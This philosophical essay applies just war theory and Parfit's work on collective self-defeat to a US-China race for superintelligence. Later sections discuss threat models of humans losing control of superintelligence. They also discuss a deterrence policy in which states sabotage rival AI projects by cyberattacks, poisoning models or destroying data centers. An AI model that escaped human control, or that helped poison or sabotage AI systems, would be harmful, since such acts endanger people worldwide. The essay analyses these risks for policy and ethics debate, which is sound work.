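The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave more weight to the legal effects in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He agreed that only one side can be in the right. But states have no common judge, and if each claimed all the rights of war for itself and treated its enemies as criminals, wars would become crueller and harder to end. He concluded that nations should treat a formal war as just on both sides in its effects. This spares the unjust side punishment but doesn't make its conduct right. No-fault car insurance is similar, because it pays both drivers after a crash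 without finding that both drove well.

Diplomats could apply Vattel's idea to AI by proposing the same limits for the United States and China without first settling which government would make better use of superintelligence. Neither government could then cite the equal terms as proof that it had been right to race.

### Do soldiers on both sides have the same rights?

The modern version of this dispute is mostly about soldiers. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whether or not their country's cause is just. They didn't start the war, many had little choice about fighting in it, and each has become a danger to the other. Walzer doesn't extend this equality to political leaders, and he regards those who start wars of aggression as criminals.

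Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, rejected the equality of soldiers in *Killing in War* (2009). In ordinary life, he argued, people don't lose their right not to be attacked merely by becoming dangerous. A bank guard who draws a gun on a robber endangers him, but the robber doesn't gain a right to shoot the guard in self-defense. For McMahan, soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are in much the same position as the robber. Their government may have lied to them or threatened them with prison, and that may excuse them. But an excuse only reduces or removes blame and, unlike a justification, doesn't make an act permissible.

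The two disagree less about the law than about morality. McMahan accepts that, for now, the laws of war should treat soldiers on both sides alike. His reasoning is similar to Vattel's. Nearly all soldiers think their own side is just, so a law that gave rights only to soldiers on the just side would restrain hardly anyone.

Walzer's view does little to help governments that want to race, since he denies moral equality to the leaders who choose war. The people most like soldiers in an AI race are the researchers and engineers. But few are conscripts, and most could find other well-paid work, so they can't easily say they had no choice. Many also know more about the dangers than the public does. McMahan would ask each of them whether their project is justified, and Victoria would probably class the senior ones with the king's councillors.

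### Permissible or only forgivable?

Suppose both governments inquire honestly and decide to race. In Gentili's view, racing might then be permissible for both. Victoria, Grotius and McMahan would say that a government could do wrong and still be blameless. If racing needs a just cause, then good faith on both sides makes the race forgivable, but not permissible for both.

Someone might object that a government acting on the best evidence is justified in the evidence-relative sense, not merely excused. The choice between "justified" and "excused" is partly a matter of wording, but it shouldn't obscure what happens when the evidence turns out to be misleading.

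Victoria held that someone who fights in good faith and later learns that the war was unjust must return whatever he took and still has, but needn't pay for what he has used up. Victoria compares him to a guest who eats at a banquet without knowing that the food is stolen. A country that won a race to superintelligence and then found that its fears had been baseless would still have its decisive strategic advantage, so by Victoria's rule it ought to give it up. It is hard to imagine a government doing that, which is a strong reason to insist on the inquiry before the race begins.

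In addition to the rule about returning gains, which applies to a winner who was wrong, Victoria limits what a winner who was right may do. Mantovanni (2017), in *Algunas notas sobre la teoría de la “guerra justa” en Francisco Suárez*, quotes the historian Regout on how Victoria and Suárez differed. Both accepted that an invincible error could lead each side to think its war was just. For Suárez this was only a theoretical point, but Victoria concluded that a ruler who knows his enemy is acting in good faith may use only the force he needs to secure his rights, and may not punish him. A rival would have less reason to fear losing an AI race if it could count on the winner to show this restraint, but nobody could force a country with a decisive strategic advantage to do so.

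Both sides can also be justified without either being mistaken. Victoria lets an army with a just cause fire on a fortress, even though innocent people inside will die, if there is no other way to win and the good outweighs the harm. He says elsewhere that innocent people may defend themselves against anyone who tries to kill them. Suppose the townspeople inside the fortress don't support the war but can disable the cannon. The gunners aren't aiming at them, but it would be strange to say that the townspeople must stand still and be killed. If the gunners may fire and the townspeople may stop them, both are justified. In 2008 the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff used cases like this to argue, against McMahan, that soldiers on opposite sides are often moral equals.

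The impartial version of the racing argument has the same structure as the case for firing the cannon, since it accepts harm to innocent people to prevent something worse. Even if the American version is sound, ordinary people in China would have done nothing to deserve foreign domination, and they might be justified in resisting it. So the symmetry objection can't defeat the American argument just by showing that the Chinese have good reason to resist. Nor would a sound American argument oblige the Chinese to give in. But it wouldn't follow that China may resist by racing, because that would also endanger people in other countries, while the townspeople who disable the cannon put no bystander at risk.

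### Racing isn't yet an attack

All these writers are concerned with killing. A country that trains a powerful AI system hasn't killed anyone or crossed a border by doing so, so it may not need the kind of just cause that a war needs. It also hasn't given its rival a cause for war by Victoria's standard, which requires a wrong already done, though Gentili would have allowed a preventive war out of fear of what the rival might do later. The comparison with soldiers is weaker still, because their rights concern how people may fight once a war has begun, and in a race nobody is fighting yet.

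The tradition applies more directly to the danger that a race creates for everyone else. Victoria imagines that the King of France has a valid claim to Milan but can recover it only through a war that would devastate both France and Milan, and concludes that he must give up the claim. A government could likewise have the better cause and still be wrong to race if humans would likely lose control of AI as a result. The good faith of both governments wouldn't make the systems easier to control.

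In 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about artificial intelligence. OSV News (2026) reports that he called just war theory "outdated", except for self-defense in the strictest sense, and said people had too often used it to justify any kind of war. The USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary from the American bishops, says that he blamed a "new arms race" partly on economic and political interests opposed to peace.

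His complaint is fair to Gentili, who asked for little more than a plausible claim. It is less fair to Victoria, who set out to stop rulers from justifying a war merely by believing in it. But Victoria's rules have a serious weakness. He admitted that princes judge their own cases because they have no superior, so the ruler who wants the war also decides whether he has inquired carefully enough. The governments in an AI race would also be judging their own inquiries.

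## May a state act first because it fears what a rival will do?

The theologian Francisco de Vitoria (the Victoria of the last section) allowed war only in answer to a wrong already done. A government that attacks out of fear is answering a wrong that the other side hasn't done yet and may never do. Such a war is called preventive if the feared attack isn't imminent, and preemptive if the attack is about to begin, as when enemy tanks are gathering at the border.

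In September 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act first against its enemies "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where they would strike. It called this preemption, but most philosophers who wrote about it thought it was prevention under a more respectable name. The United States invaded Iraq six months later. The resulting dispute produced moral philosophers' closest study of the symmetry objection.

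### Grounds that fit both sides

The administration gave three main grounds for calling the invasion self-defense: Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, it had recently fought aggressive wars, and it had made hostile speeches about the United States. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, repeats the critics' immediate reply that all three were also true of the United States. Nobody in the administration would have agreed that this entitled Iraq, Iran or North Korea to attack America. McMahan concludes that anyone who defends preventive war must state conditions for it that he could accept when other countries apply them.

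This argument proves that the three grounds weren't enough to justify the invasion, because if they had been, they would also have justified an Iranian attack on Washington. It doesn't prove that the invasion was wrong, but a supporter of the war needed some further ground that was true of Iraq and false of the United States.

The natural way to distinguish the two countries is to count only unjust threats. On this view Iraq threatened aggression, while the United States merely reacted to the aggression of others. McMahan accepts that preventive war could be right only against an unjust threat, but he gives two answers. First, he lists countries that he thinks the United States has wronged, from Guatemala and Chile to Vietnam and Cambodia. A supporter of the war could dispute the list, but his second answer doesn't depend on it. Citizens of most countries, McMahan says, "cherish the same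 patriotic delusions" and believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. Governments would therefore keep misapplying even a correct rule. Similarly, according to an article from the Carnegie Council, the victims of an attack always call it aggression, and the perpetrators always call it preventive or preemptive.

The second answer concerns what happens when governments use a principle, not whether the principle is true. The principle "Race if your rival's victory would be worse for the world" might justify racing by only one side. But if both governments followed it, both would race, since each would decide that its rival's victory would be worse. The symmetry objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that lets every government judge its own case than against one side's argument for racing.

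McMahan credits one complication to the American philosopher David Luban. We expect moral rules to apply to everyone alike because we think people are moral equals, and it is less obvious that states are. A defender of American power might say that the country's role in the world entitles it to do what others may not. But according to Byrne's (2011) review of a collection of essays on the subject, Luban strongly criticizes the idea that American dominance exempts the United States from justifying its preventive attacks.

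### What if every state followed the rule?

In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) judges a rule about war by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. Kant similarly asked whether one could will that everybody act on a principle, but Luban counts the deaths that would result. He tests the general rule that a state may attack a potential enemy whenever fighting now would go better than fighting later.

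Luban thinks a general rule allowing preventive war would permit far too many wars. Even Henry Kissinger warned against making prevention a universal principle, pointing out that it would let India and Pakistan attack each other. Luban adds that in the Cold War it would have justified a first strike by whichever superpower saw a good opportunity. The rule would also rely on human judgment where it is least reliable. Leaders can't estimate a distant threat with any precision, and the rival's own leaders may not know what they will want in five years. Once the war has started, nobody can find out whether the feared attack would have come.

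Luban's most important objection is that the rule would create the threats it is supposed to remove, much as a security dilemma does. If my rival may attack me because he fears me, I gain a new reason to fear him, and so a reason to attack him. Luban borrows an image from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two armed rivals may each have to fire first because the other might do so out of the same fear. (Luban adds that dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, but he puts less weight on this, because his other objections apply to honest ones as well.)

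In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) disputes the claim that a general permission would mean more destruction. He ran computer tournaments in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack. Some players mostly copied the opponent's last move, while others sometimes struck first when an attack was coming. The preventive players often did better, and with some settings both sides together suffered less damage. These benefits held only while mistaken preventive attacks stayed below roughly 10%, and total destruction increased when the rate was well above that level.

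Dipert admits that the 10% figure depends heavily on the payoffs he chose. A bigger problem is that a government can't set its error rate the way a programmer can. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, the most famous preventive war of the period, was fought over weapons that turned out not to exist.

Dipert's practical advice is more useful than his tournaments. He says that if a government can't persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services, it has strong evidence that its case isn't good enough. This test lets a government check its certainty against that of other governments. But a government with sympathetic allies can pass it easily. Dipert thought that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough in 2003.

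### Does "rogue state" name a real difference?

Luban thinks preventive war can sometimes be justified, as it might have been if Britain and France had attacked Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s, before it had finished rearming. He looks for a rule that would allow that war without allowing many others. He would permit preventive war only against rogue states, by which he means militaristic states that have an ideology favoring violence and a record of acting on it, and that are building up the means to threaten others. An attack by such a state may be years away, but it is so probable that Luban is willing to treat it as imminent.

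He limits the exception to the threatened country, so even if Saddam Hussein had been building nuclear weapons, that might have justified a war by Iran or Israel but not by the United States. The threat must also be of armed attack, not economic harm. Otherwise Japan would have been justified in bombing Pearl Harbor, since it depended on imported raw materials and the American navy could cut them off.

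A state also may not add up small risks over many years to justify attacking first. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year. The chance of at least one attack passes 80% after a little over 15 years (0.9^15 is about 0.2). Luban refuses to call such an attack imminent. A yearly risk of 10% suggests that the rival does not currently intend to attack, and the 80% mostly reflects the possibility that something will change. People who say that China is bound to race for superintelligence eventually are often adding up risks in the same way.

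The philosopher Henry Shue is less willing to make exceptions. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue 2005) starts from a world in which states generally accept that they may not attack first. In that world a state can usually wait safely, so its rival can wait too, which makes waiting safer still. If governments give up the rule, each has to worry that the other is worried, which makes waiting less safe for both. Shue allows that this danger disappears with an enemy determined to attack whatever happens, because threats can't make it any more hostile. But he knew of no such government at the time.

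Shue complains that "rogue states" in practice means "every government the Bush administration calls a rogue state, at any given time". A government that thinks it may be next on the list gains a new reason to strike first. Shue's best example is John Bolton, then in charge of arms control, who told reporters that whether Iraq had possessed the weapons wasn't really the issue, since Saddam had kept "a coterie" of scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

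Shue treats Luban as largely a defender of the Bush policy, which is a little unfair, since Luban gave criteria and concluded that the Iraq war probably didn't meet them. The label "rogue state" can pick out a real asymmetry if it depends on facts about a state's conduct and the accuser is willing to take the same test. If the accuser simply decides who belongs on the list, the label is just another name for an enemy, and the enemy can draw up its own list. Luban was willing to apply the test to the United States, which, in a later remark quoted by Byrne, he said "can reasonably be suspected of veering toward rogue status".

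David Rodin, another contributor to the book that Byrne reviewed, objects that every modern army plans for attack as well as defense, so planning for war can't be what distinguishes an aggressor. Large data centers and military AI programs don't distinguish one either, because both of the main rivals, the United States and China, have them. Anyone in one country who wants to call the other a rogue in AI needs evidence about what the other government means to do with the technology.

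### What has the target done?

McMahan thinks that focusing on the frightened state leaves out the main question, which is what the target has done to lose its protection. In his terms, a person is liable to attack if he has, by his own conduct, lost his right not to be attacked, so that attacking him doesn't wrong him.

McMahan compares two cases. In the first, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has genes that give him a better than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. He already torments animals, but he has committed no crime. Perhaps we may lock him up for life, but McMahan says we would still wrong him by doing so, as we might wrong a healthy-looking traveler by quarantining him for years. We would owe the boy compensation and as normal and happy a life as we could arrange.

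In the second case, an illness will temporarily paralyze you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you then, and you find the plan worked out in his diary. The police think you are delusional, and there is nowhere to hide. McMahan believes that you may kill the enemy first and that doing so doesn't wrong him. The boy may be just as likely to kill, but the enemy, unlike the boy, has chosen to put your life in danger.

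McMahan thinks that states can become liable in similar ways. One way is to commit an offense that itself increases the danger, as Iraq would have done if it had kept forbidden weapons in breach of the 1991 ceasefire. Another is to prepare an attack. His example is Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was about to start operating when Israel bombed it in 1981. An official Iraqi newspaper had said that the reactor was meant to be used against "the Zionist enemy", and bombing it any later would have spread radioactive material. It matters to McMahan that the target was a building and that Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers would be away. He writes that nobody was hurt, though other accounts report eleven deaths.

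A full-scale preventive war is much harder to defend, because most of the soldiers it kills are not responsible for the planned attack and may never have heard of it. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but rarely is in practice.

By this standard, a country that is merely good at AI has done nothing to make itself liable, even if, like the boy, it may soon be very dangerous. It hasn't broken a ceasefire, and there is no treaty on superintelligence for it to break. A leader who announced that he would use superintelligence to rule the world would be much more like the man with the diary. Talk of "winning the race" falls somewhere between, because winning might mean selling the most software or making every other army useless. Politicians who leave the meaning open give their rivals a reason to assume the worst.

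Loss of control is a different kind of threat. McMahan's test is whether someone is responsible for an unjust threat, and a person can be responsible without malice, as a drunk driver is. If racing recklessly is enough to meet this test, each racer makes itself liable to the other, and neither can complain when the other acts to stop it. Luban would resist this step because he worries that if any serious danger could justify an attack, a country that knowingly emitted a lot of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target.

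### Countries that aren't racing

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Most of their governments aren't trying to build superintelligence, and the people themselves have threatened nobody. Yet if humans lose control of a superintelligence, these people will suffer as much as the citizens of the country that built it.

If two feuding neighbors in the same apartment building each stored explosives in the basement because the other did, each could explain himself by pointing to the other. But neither explanation would satisfy the family on the third floor, whom both men are putting in danger.

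Liability can't justify the risk that racing imposes on people outside the race. An American official might tell China's leaders that they brought the risk on themselves by racing, but she can't say that to people in Kenya or Peru. She can tell them only that the need is great enough to override their right not to be put in danger. In McMahan's account, that is the harder kind of justification, which we would also need for locking up the boy. The danger must be very likely, there must be no less harmful way to avert it, and we would owe something to the people we wronged. Nobody could compensate the Kenyans and Peruvians after a catastrophe, so they would have to receive anything owed to them beforehand, perhaps as a share in the benefits and a say in how much risk to take.

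Advocates of racing have a serious reply. Kenyans and Peruvians would also live under Chinese domination if China won, so the United States is protecting them too. That may be true, and the impartial version of the racing argument depends on it. But a bodyguard ought to ask his client before exposing him to a 10% chance of death, and the United States hasn't asked the Kenyans or Peruvians. The Chinese government could also offer them the same protection, and it would be odd to let either government decide which protector they prefer.

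Luban tried to keep preventive war rare by reserving it for threatened states, which in the case of Germany in 1935 meant a handful of countries. If loss of control counted as a threat of the right kind, this limit would exclude no country, and Brazil would have as good a claim to sabotage American data centers as China would.

### The rival's case for sabotage

McMahan lists three conditions under which many people feel that preventive war would be right: there is compelling evidence that the other state will attack unjustly, defense will be impossible or much harder later, and peaceful means have failed or seem bound to fail. The racing argument gives the rival grounds to claim that the second condition is met. If whoever gets superintelligence first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, the time to stop the leader is before it gets there. A leader who refuses to discuss limits also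 strengthens the rival's case that peaceful means have failed or seem bound to fail.

The first condition is harder to meet because the rival needs evidence that the winner would abuse its power. But the leader can do little to prove that it wouldn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who count preventive war among five catastrophic risks of AI, think such a war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. An advocate of racing can still condemn sabotage as an act of war. But if he tells his own government that second place means subjection, he can't consistently tell the rival that it has nothing to fear from second place.

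In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a policy based on this symmetry. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each power would warn the others that it would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and since every power would expect this, none would make such a bid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

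The proposal gives each side the same permission to stop the other, so no one has to decide which country deserves to win. Its milder measures also avoid most of McMahan's worry about killing the innocent. A cyberattack that ruins a training run may cost a company a fortune without hurting anyone, whereas the strike on Osirak killed people.

Threatening sabotage may not work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability would require each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing what a rival is doing is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also skeptical in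 *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how these weaknesses could become dangerous. If companies get much better at keeping out spies and hackers, sabotage will no longer work and only missiles will be left. A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence inside. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will reduce the need for huge data centers, and bombing can't destroy an algorithm. Even so, they think the idea deserves more study, since it could give safety research more time and the race it would replace could also lead to nuclear war.

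Shue's work also suggests that a threat of preventive attack must be clear about what would trigger it. Vagueness can help an ordinary deterrent threat, because a cautious enemy stays well back from a line it can't see. But when the threat is of preventive attack, vagueness gives everyone who might be over the line a reason to strike first. Mutual assured AI malfunction deters by threatening a preventive attack, so it needs a line that both sides can recognize. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but a bid for superintelligence may look from outside like a large order of computer chips. The coterie of scientists that Bolton pointed to wouldn't identify such a bid either, since any AI lab would have one.

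In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by restating their premise that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states will want to sabotage rivals anyway, and the choice is whether to organize that sabotage. This is a good reply to people who imagine that the United States could finish the race without interference, but a weaker one to people who think organized sabotage would still go wrong.

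### Building and bombing

Racing is easier to justify than attacking. A preventive war kills people on purpose, most of whom aren't morally liable to be killed, whereas a race endangers people as a side effect. A government that learns its fears were mistaken can slow down, but it can't bring back people it has killed. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, a state that builds up its own strength must keep living with the danger, because its safety depends partly on what its rival decides, while preventive war is tempting because it seems to offer a way to end the danger for good.

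This last difference holds for ordinary arms races, but it may not hold for this one. If the advocates are right about decisive strategic advantage, the winner will no longer depend on anything its rival decides. It will have achieved what a preventive war is meant to achieve, without fighting. So a government needs less justification to start racing than to start a war, but it may need nearly as much to finish the race.

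A state that fears a rival may still harden its computer networks, guard its laboratories and study how AI systems fail. It needs no evidence of the rival's guilt, just as a homeowner needs no evidence against a particular burglar before buying a lock. These measures pass McMahan's consistency test easily, because each side could watch the other take them without alarm. Racing doesn't pass as easily. Most people who recommend it do so because they think the other side's racing is intolerable, so they owe everyone, including the other side, an explanation of why their own is different.

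## Can reasoning that is right for each side be wrong for both?

Each commuter in a crowded city gets to work faster by driving than by taking the bus, whatever the others do. But if they all drive, the traffic makes everyone slower than if they had all taken the bus. Parfit (1984) gives this example in *Reasons and Persons*, which examines how people can defeat their own aims without anyone making a mistake. Two governments that race because each fears the other may be in the same position as the drivers.

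### How a principle defeats itself

Parfit calls a principle directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims under that principle will turn out worse than if nobody had. Someone successfully follows a principle when he does whichever act, of those open to him, best achieves the aim it gives him. All the drivers do this. ("Directly" means that the harm comes from what people do. A man who makes himself miserable by thinking constantly about his own happiness has a different problem, which comes from his character.)

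When a principle gives different people different aims, reasoning that is right for each of them can be wrong for all of them together. Each commuter wants a short journey for himself, and by driving he saves a few minutes but adds more than that to the others' journeys in total. The problem also depends on his choice not affecting theirs. If his driving persuaded everyone else to drive, he might do better to take the bus.

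A principle that gives everyone the same aim can't defeat itself in this way, because people never have to disobey it to get the best result. Suppose all the commuters want the average journey to be as short as possible. If their choices produce the shortest possible average, nobody could have made it shorter by choosing differently, so everyone has successfully followed the principle.

In the self-interested version of the racing argument, the United States and China each aim to make themselves safer. If each is safer racing whatever the other does, both will race. The argument is self-defeating if this leaves both less safe than if neither had raced.

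Parfit considers the Cold War arms race as a possible case of this kind, but he has doubts. If each superpower had to decide in secret whether to develop a new weapon, neither could respond to the other's choice, and the reasoning might hold. But each could see the weapons that the other deployed, and they faced similar decisions repeatedly, so if one held back, the other might have done the same later. There may be less opportunity for this in a race to superintelligence, because the loser won't have a later chance to respond if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage.

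### Self-interest and duty

Parfit doesn't think that self-interest is refuted by being self-defeating for groups. It is a principle about what each person has reason to do, and someone who accepts it needn't claim that it works well for groups. A commuter stuck in traffic can say that the bus would have been slower still, and that other people's cars made him late, not his own. If people from a city where everyone takes the bus tell him that they get to work sooner, he can agree and say that they are lucky to have such neighbors. He can even vote to ban cars from the center of town, since he would then be choosing a rule for everyone and not just for himself.

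A government that appeals only to the national interest can reply in the same way. It can call the race a misfortune, blame its rival and keep racing. Parfit would find no contradiction in that.

Parfit is much more critical of morality. Most people think they ought to put their own children before strangers' children. Parfit imagines two parents, strangers who can't communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, whereas six would have lived if both had saved the other's.

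On most views, a morality is an answer to the question of how we should all act. Parfit concludes that a moral rule needs revising if everyone's children do worse when all parents follow it. He makes an exception for cases as extreme as this one, because a parent who could let her own child die might not love her children enough. But he sees much less reason for such exceptions in other relationships, and says that governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when this would be better for all their citizens.

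The revised duty is to stop favoring one's own people when enough others will do the same. "Enough" means that those who stop do better for their own people than if nobody had stopped. With only two rivals, both must stop. So the United States should hold back if China will, but this argument gives it no duty to hold back alone.

Officials who say their first duty is to their own citizens are making a moral claim, so they can't use the commuter's reply. Unlike the two parents, they can also talk to the other side. Parfit observes that parents who could talk would do best for their own children by promising to stop putting them first, provided the other parents promised the same. An official who takes her duty to her citizens seriously should therefore seek such a deal, even if she cares nothing for foreigners.

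An advocate of racing could deny that a morality has to succeed for everyone at once. Parfit found that denial implausible, and he also argued that people go wrong when they ignore the effects of what they do together. But in *What We Together Do* (1988), he took back his claim that we need to consider these effects, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". The objection to a duty to race now rests mainly on the idea that morality is a shared code. Many philosophers accept that idea, but someone who thinks a government owes loyalty to its own people, whatever other governments do, can reject it.

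### Two sides that both want the best for the world

The impartial version of the racing argument gives both governments the same aim, but it avoids these problems only if the governments also agree about what would achieve that aim.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $1,000 and want to save as many lives as possible in a poor district. The district council will pay for either mosquito nets or clean wells, and is equally likely to choose either. Ana is sure that nets would save far more lives, and Ben is just as sure about wells. Each can spend the money on medicine, which they agree would save a few lives, or on a campaign to sway the council. If only one campaigns, the council funds that person's project. If both do, the campaigns cancel out. So each campaigns, nobody buys medicine, and the council's choice is as uncertain as before. Ana and Ben would both judge this outcome worse than if neither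 had campaigned.

In a sense, Parfit's proof still holds. If nets really are better, Ben's campaign made things worse, so he didn't successfully follow the principle of saving the most lives, though he had no way of knowing that. The proof covers people who in fact do what is best, but people who share a goal can still fall into the trap when they act on honest but conflicting evidence. If Ana and Ben disagreed about values, such as how much freedom matters compared with order, they wouldn't really share a goal, and the proof wouldn't apply.

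Washington and Beijing could be in the same position, with careful safety work in place of the medicine. Each could sincerely want the best future for the world, race to bring it about, and help produce a result that both consider worse than mutual restraint, even if they disagree about whose victory would be better.

An advocate of racing can avoid this problem by claiming that a race his side might win is better for the world than restraint by both sides, perhaps because he expects the rival to be stronger later. That is much bolder than claiming that the rival's victory would be bad.

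### Whiff and Poof

Even people who agree about everything can end up with a worse result than they could have had. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. If both push, the result is worth 10 units of good. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing.

Suppose neither pushes. Whiff and Poof have each followed the principle of doing the most good, since pushing alone would have cut the total from 6 to 0. Yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed, and in that case each would have followed the principle equally well. Regan calls the principle indeterminate because it fits both outcomes. Parfit's proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people with a shared aim can reach the best result by following the principle, not that they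 will.

Parfit (1988) compares the outcomes to a landscape in which better results are higher ground. Whiff and Poof are on the lower of two peaks, and if only one of them changes what they do, the result is worse.

The earlier example in which two states each faced a 55% risk of disaster has the same structure. Neither state gains by stopping alone when both are building superintelligence, or by building alone when both are holding back. Pursuing the national interest is therefore not strictly self-defeating there, because two states that hold back are also pursuing their interests, and both do better than if they had raced.

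Regan's remedy is for each person to find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do his part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it will do. Parfit thought this needlessly complicated. Two sensible people would both push, because the best outcome stands out and each can predict that the other will aim for it. Neither needs to be confident in that prediction. If Whiff thinks there is only a 40% chance that Poof will push, he can still expect 4 units from pushing and 3.6 from not pushing.

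Parfit admits that things could still go wrong if a believable joker told Whiff and Poof that the other would choose the worse option, but he blames the joker rather than the theory. That doesn't help much in an AI race, where many people would gain by telling each government that the other is racing. Unlike the United States and China, Whiff and Poof also know that they want the same thing.

Hayward argues in *Doing Our "Best"?* that people who want to improve the world need two kinds of reasons. They should ask what is the best each can do, and what part each would play in the best they could do together. The racing argument answers only the first question.

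*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a circular problem, similar to the security dilemma, in which companies might justify mistreating whole-brain emulations (digital copies of human brains) on the ground that their competitors would do it anyway. If every company refused, none would have that excuse. The paper also argues that the leading company has a special responsibility not to add to such a race. In AI, that responsibility would fall first on the United States, whose companies have the strongest models.

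### Could everyone race?

Luban's test resembles one proposed by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that a person should act only on a maxim he could will to be a universal law. Kant's test seems well suited to these cases. A maxim is the principle behind an act, including how the person sees his situation and what he wants to achieve. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it fails the test, because if everyone in need did the same, nobody would lend.

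The rule "Race whenever a rival's victory would be worse for us" seems to fail too. If every state followed it, they would end up in a dangerous race that none of them could reasonably want. The rule "Race if you are a democracy and your rival is a dictatorship" does better, because only one side would race if every state applied it correctly.

This shows the test's best-known weakness, which is that the result depends on how one describes the maxim. Almost any maxim can pass if it is detailed enough. "Race if you are the United States" would pass easily, since only one country could act on it.

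The usual defense is that the test applies to the maxim a person really acts on, not one made up to pass it. One could ask whether American officials would stop racing if China became a democracy, or whether they would race just as hard against France. If they would race in either case, democracy isn't part of their maxim. Even if it is, the Chinese government calls its own system a democracy, so both sides might race while claiming to follow the same law.

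A more honest maxim might be "Race if your rival is racing, and otherwise don't." Any state could will that everyone follow this. But if both sides follow it, they might both race or both hold back, and Kant's test doesn't determine which, as in Regan's example of Whiff and Poof.

### A restaurant that isn't worth robbing

Katzke and Futerman also call a race "self-defeating", but in a different sense. They accept the premises of the racing argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these premises are also a reason not to race, because if they are true, a race is likely to ruin even the country that wins it.

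Katzke and Futerman say that to win the race, a state would have to survive three dangers: war with its rivals, loss of control of the AI, and the collapse of its own political system. Even with an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 51% chance of surviving all three (0.8³).

The risk of war comes first because a country that expects superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless has reason to attack before its rival finishes building it. Katzke and Futerman think such a country might risk a limited strike on data centers or chip factories, hoping the rival wouldn't respond with all-out nuclear war.

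They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its project, but huge data centers are hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for precautions. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and a rival that can't will have more reason to attack.

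*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which sets out the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, similarly argues that the survival of the country that is behind is in danger whether the leader keeps or loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions and leave them unsure who was stronger, both of which could make war more likely.

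An advocate of racing can answer that a state with a reason to attack won't necessarily do so. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, and a nuclear-armed enemy can destroy a country today, whereas superintelligence might threaten it at some unknown date. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from building an atomic bomb. That precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because a Soviet bomb didn't threaten to make American bombs useless. The premises do raise the probability of war, but they don't show that war is likely.

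### Losing control of something unbeatable

Losing control of a machine that could defeat every army would be terrible, and advocates of racing can hardly dispute this. If superintelligence would be unstoppable in Chinese hands, they can't assume that Americans could simply switch it off when it disobeyed.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the premises make losing control more likely. A system that gave one country a decisive advantage would have to outclass every other country's AI and soldiers. It would probably need to improve extremely fast, perhaps by helping to design its own successors. Safety methods that worked on one version might then fail on the next before anyone could develop new ones.

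They say the premises make loss of control much more likely, and claim to take no position on how likely it is. Yet they sum up by calling the probability high, which doesn't follow. A risk that rises from 1% to 5% is much higher than before but still fairly low. An advocate of racing who thinks control is an easy technical problem, or that AI systems could do most of the safety research themselves, can accept the rest of this step and still want to race. It also matters how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats this as the key variable in whether a joint halt would serve each state's own interests, and finds signs that people increasingly think the harm would be great.

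The advocate's best answer may be that a country could pull ahead gradually, with time to test each system before building the next. Katzke and Futerman reply in a footnote that the country's rivals would then see defeat coming and have plenty of time to attack, and that gradual gains tend to spread to other countries.

The prediction of an attack is doubtful, because a government that falls a little further behind each month may always find a reason to wait another month. The argument that gains spread is stronger. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for a lead that may last only months.

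Abiri's argument assumes that leads vanish, and Katzke and Futerman's assumes that a lead could be decisive, so they can't both apply in full. But either assumption is a problem for the advocate of racing. If leads vanish, racing won't win a lasting advantage, and if a sudden lead could be decisive, the race is at its most dangerous.

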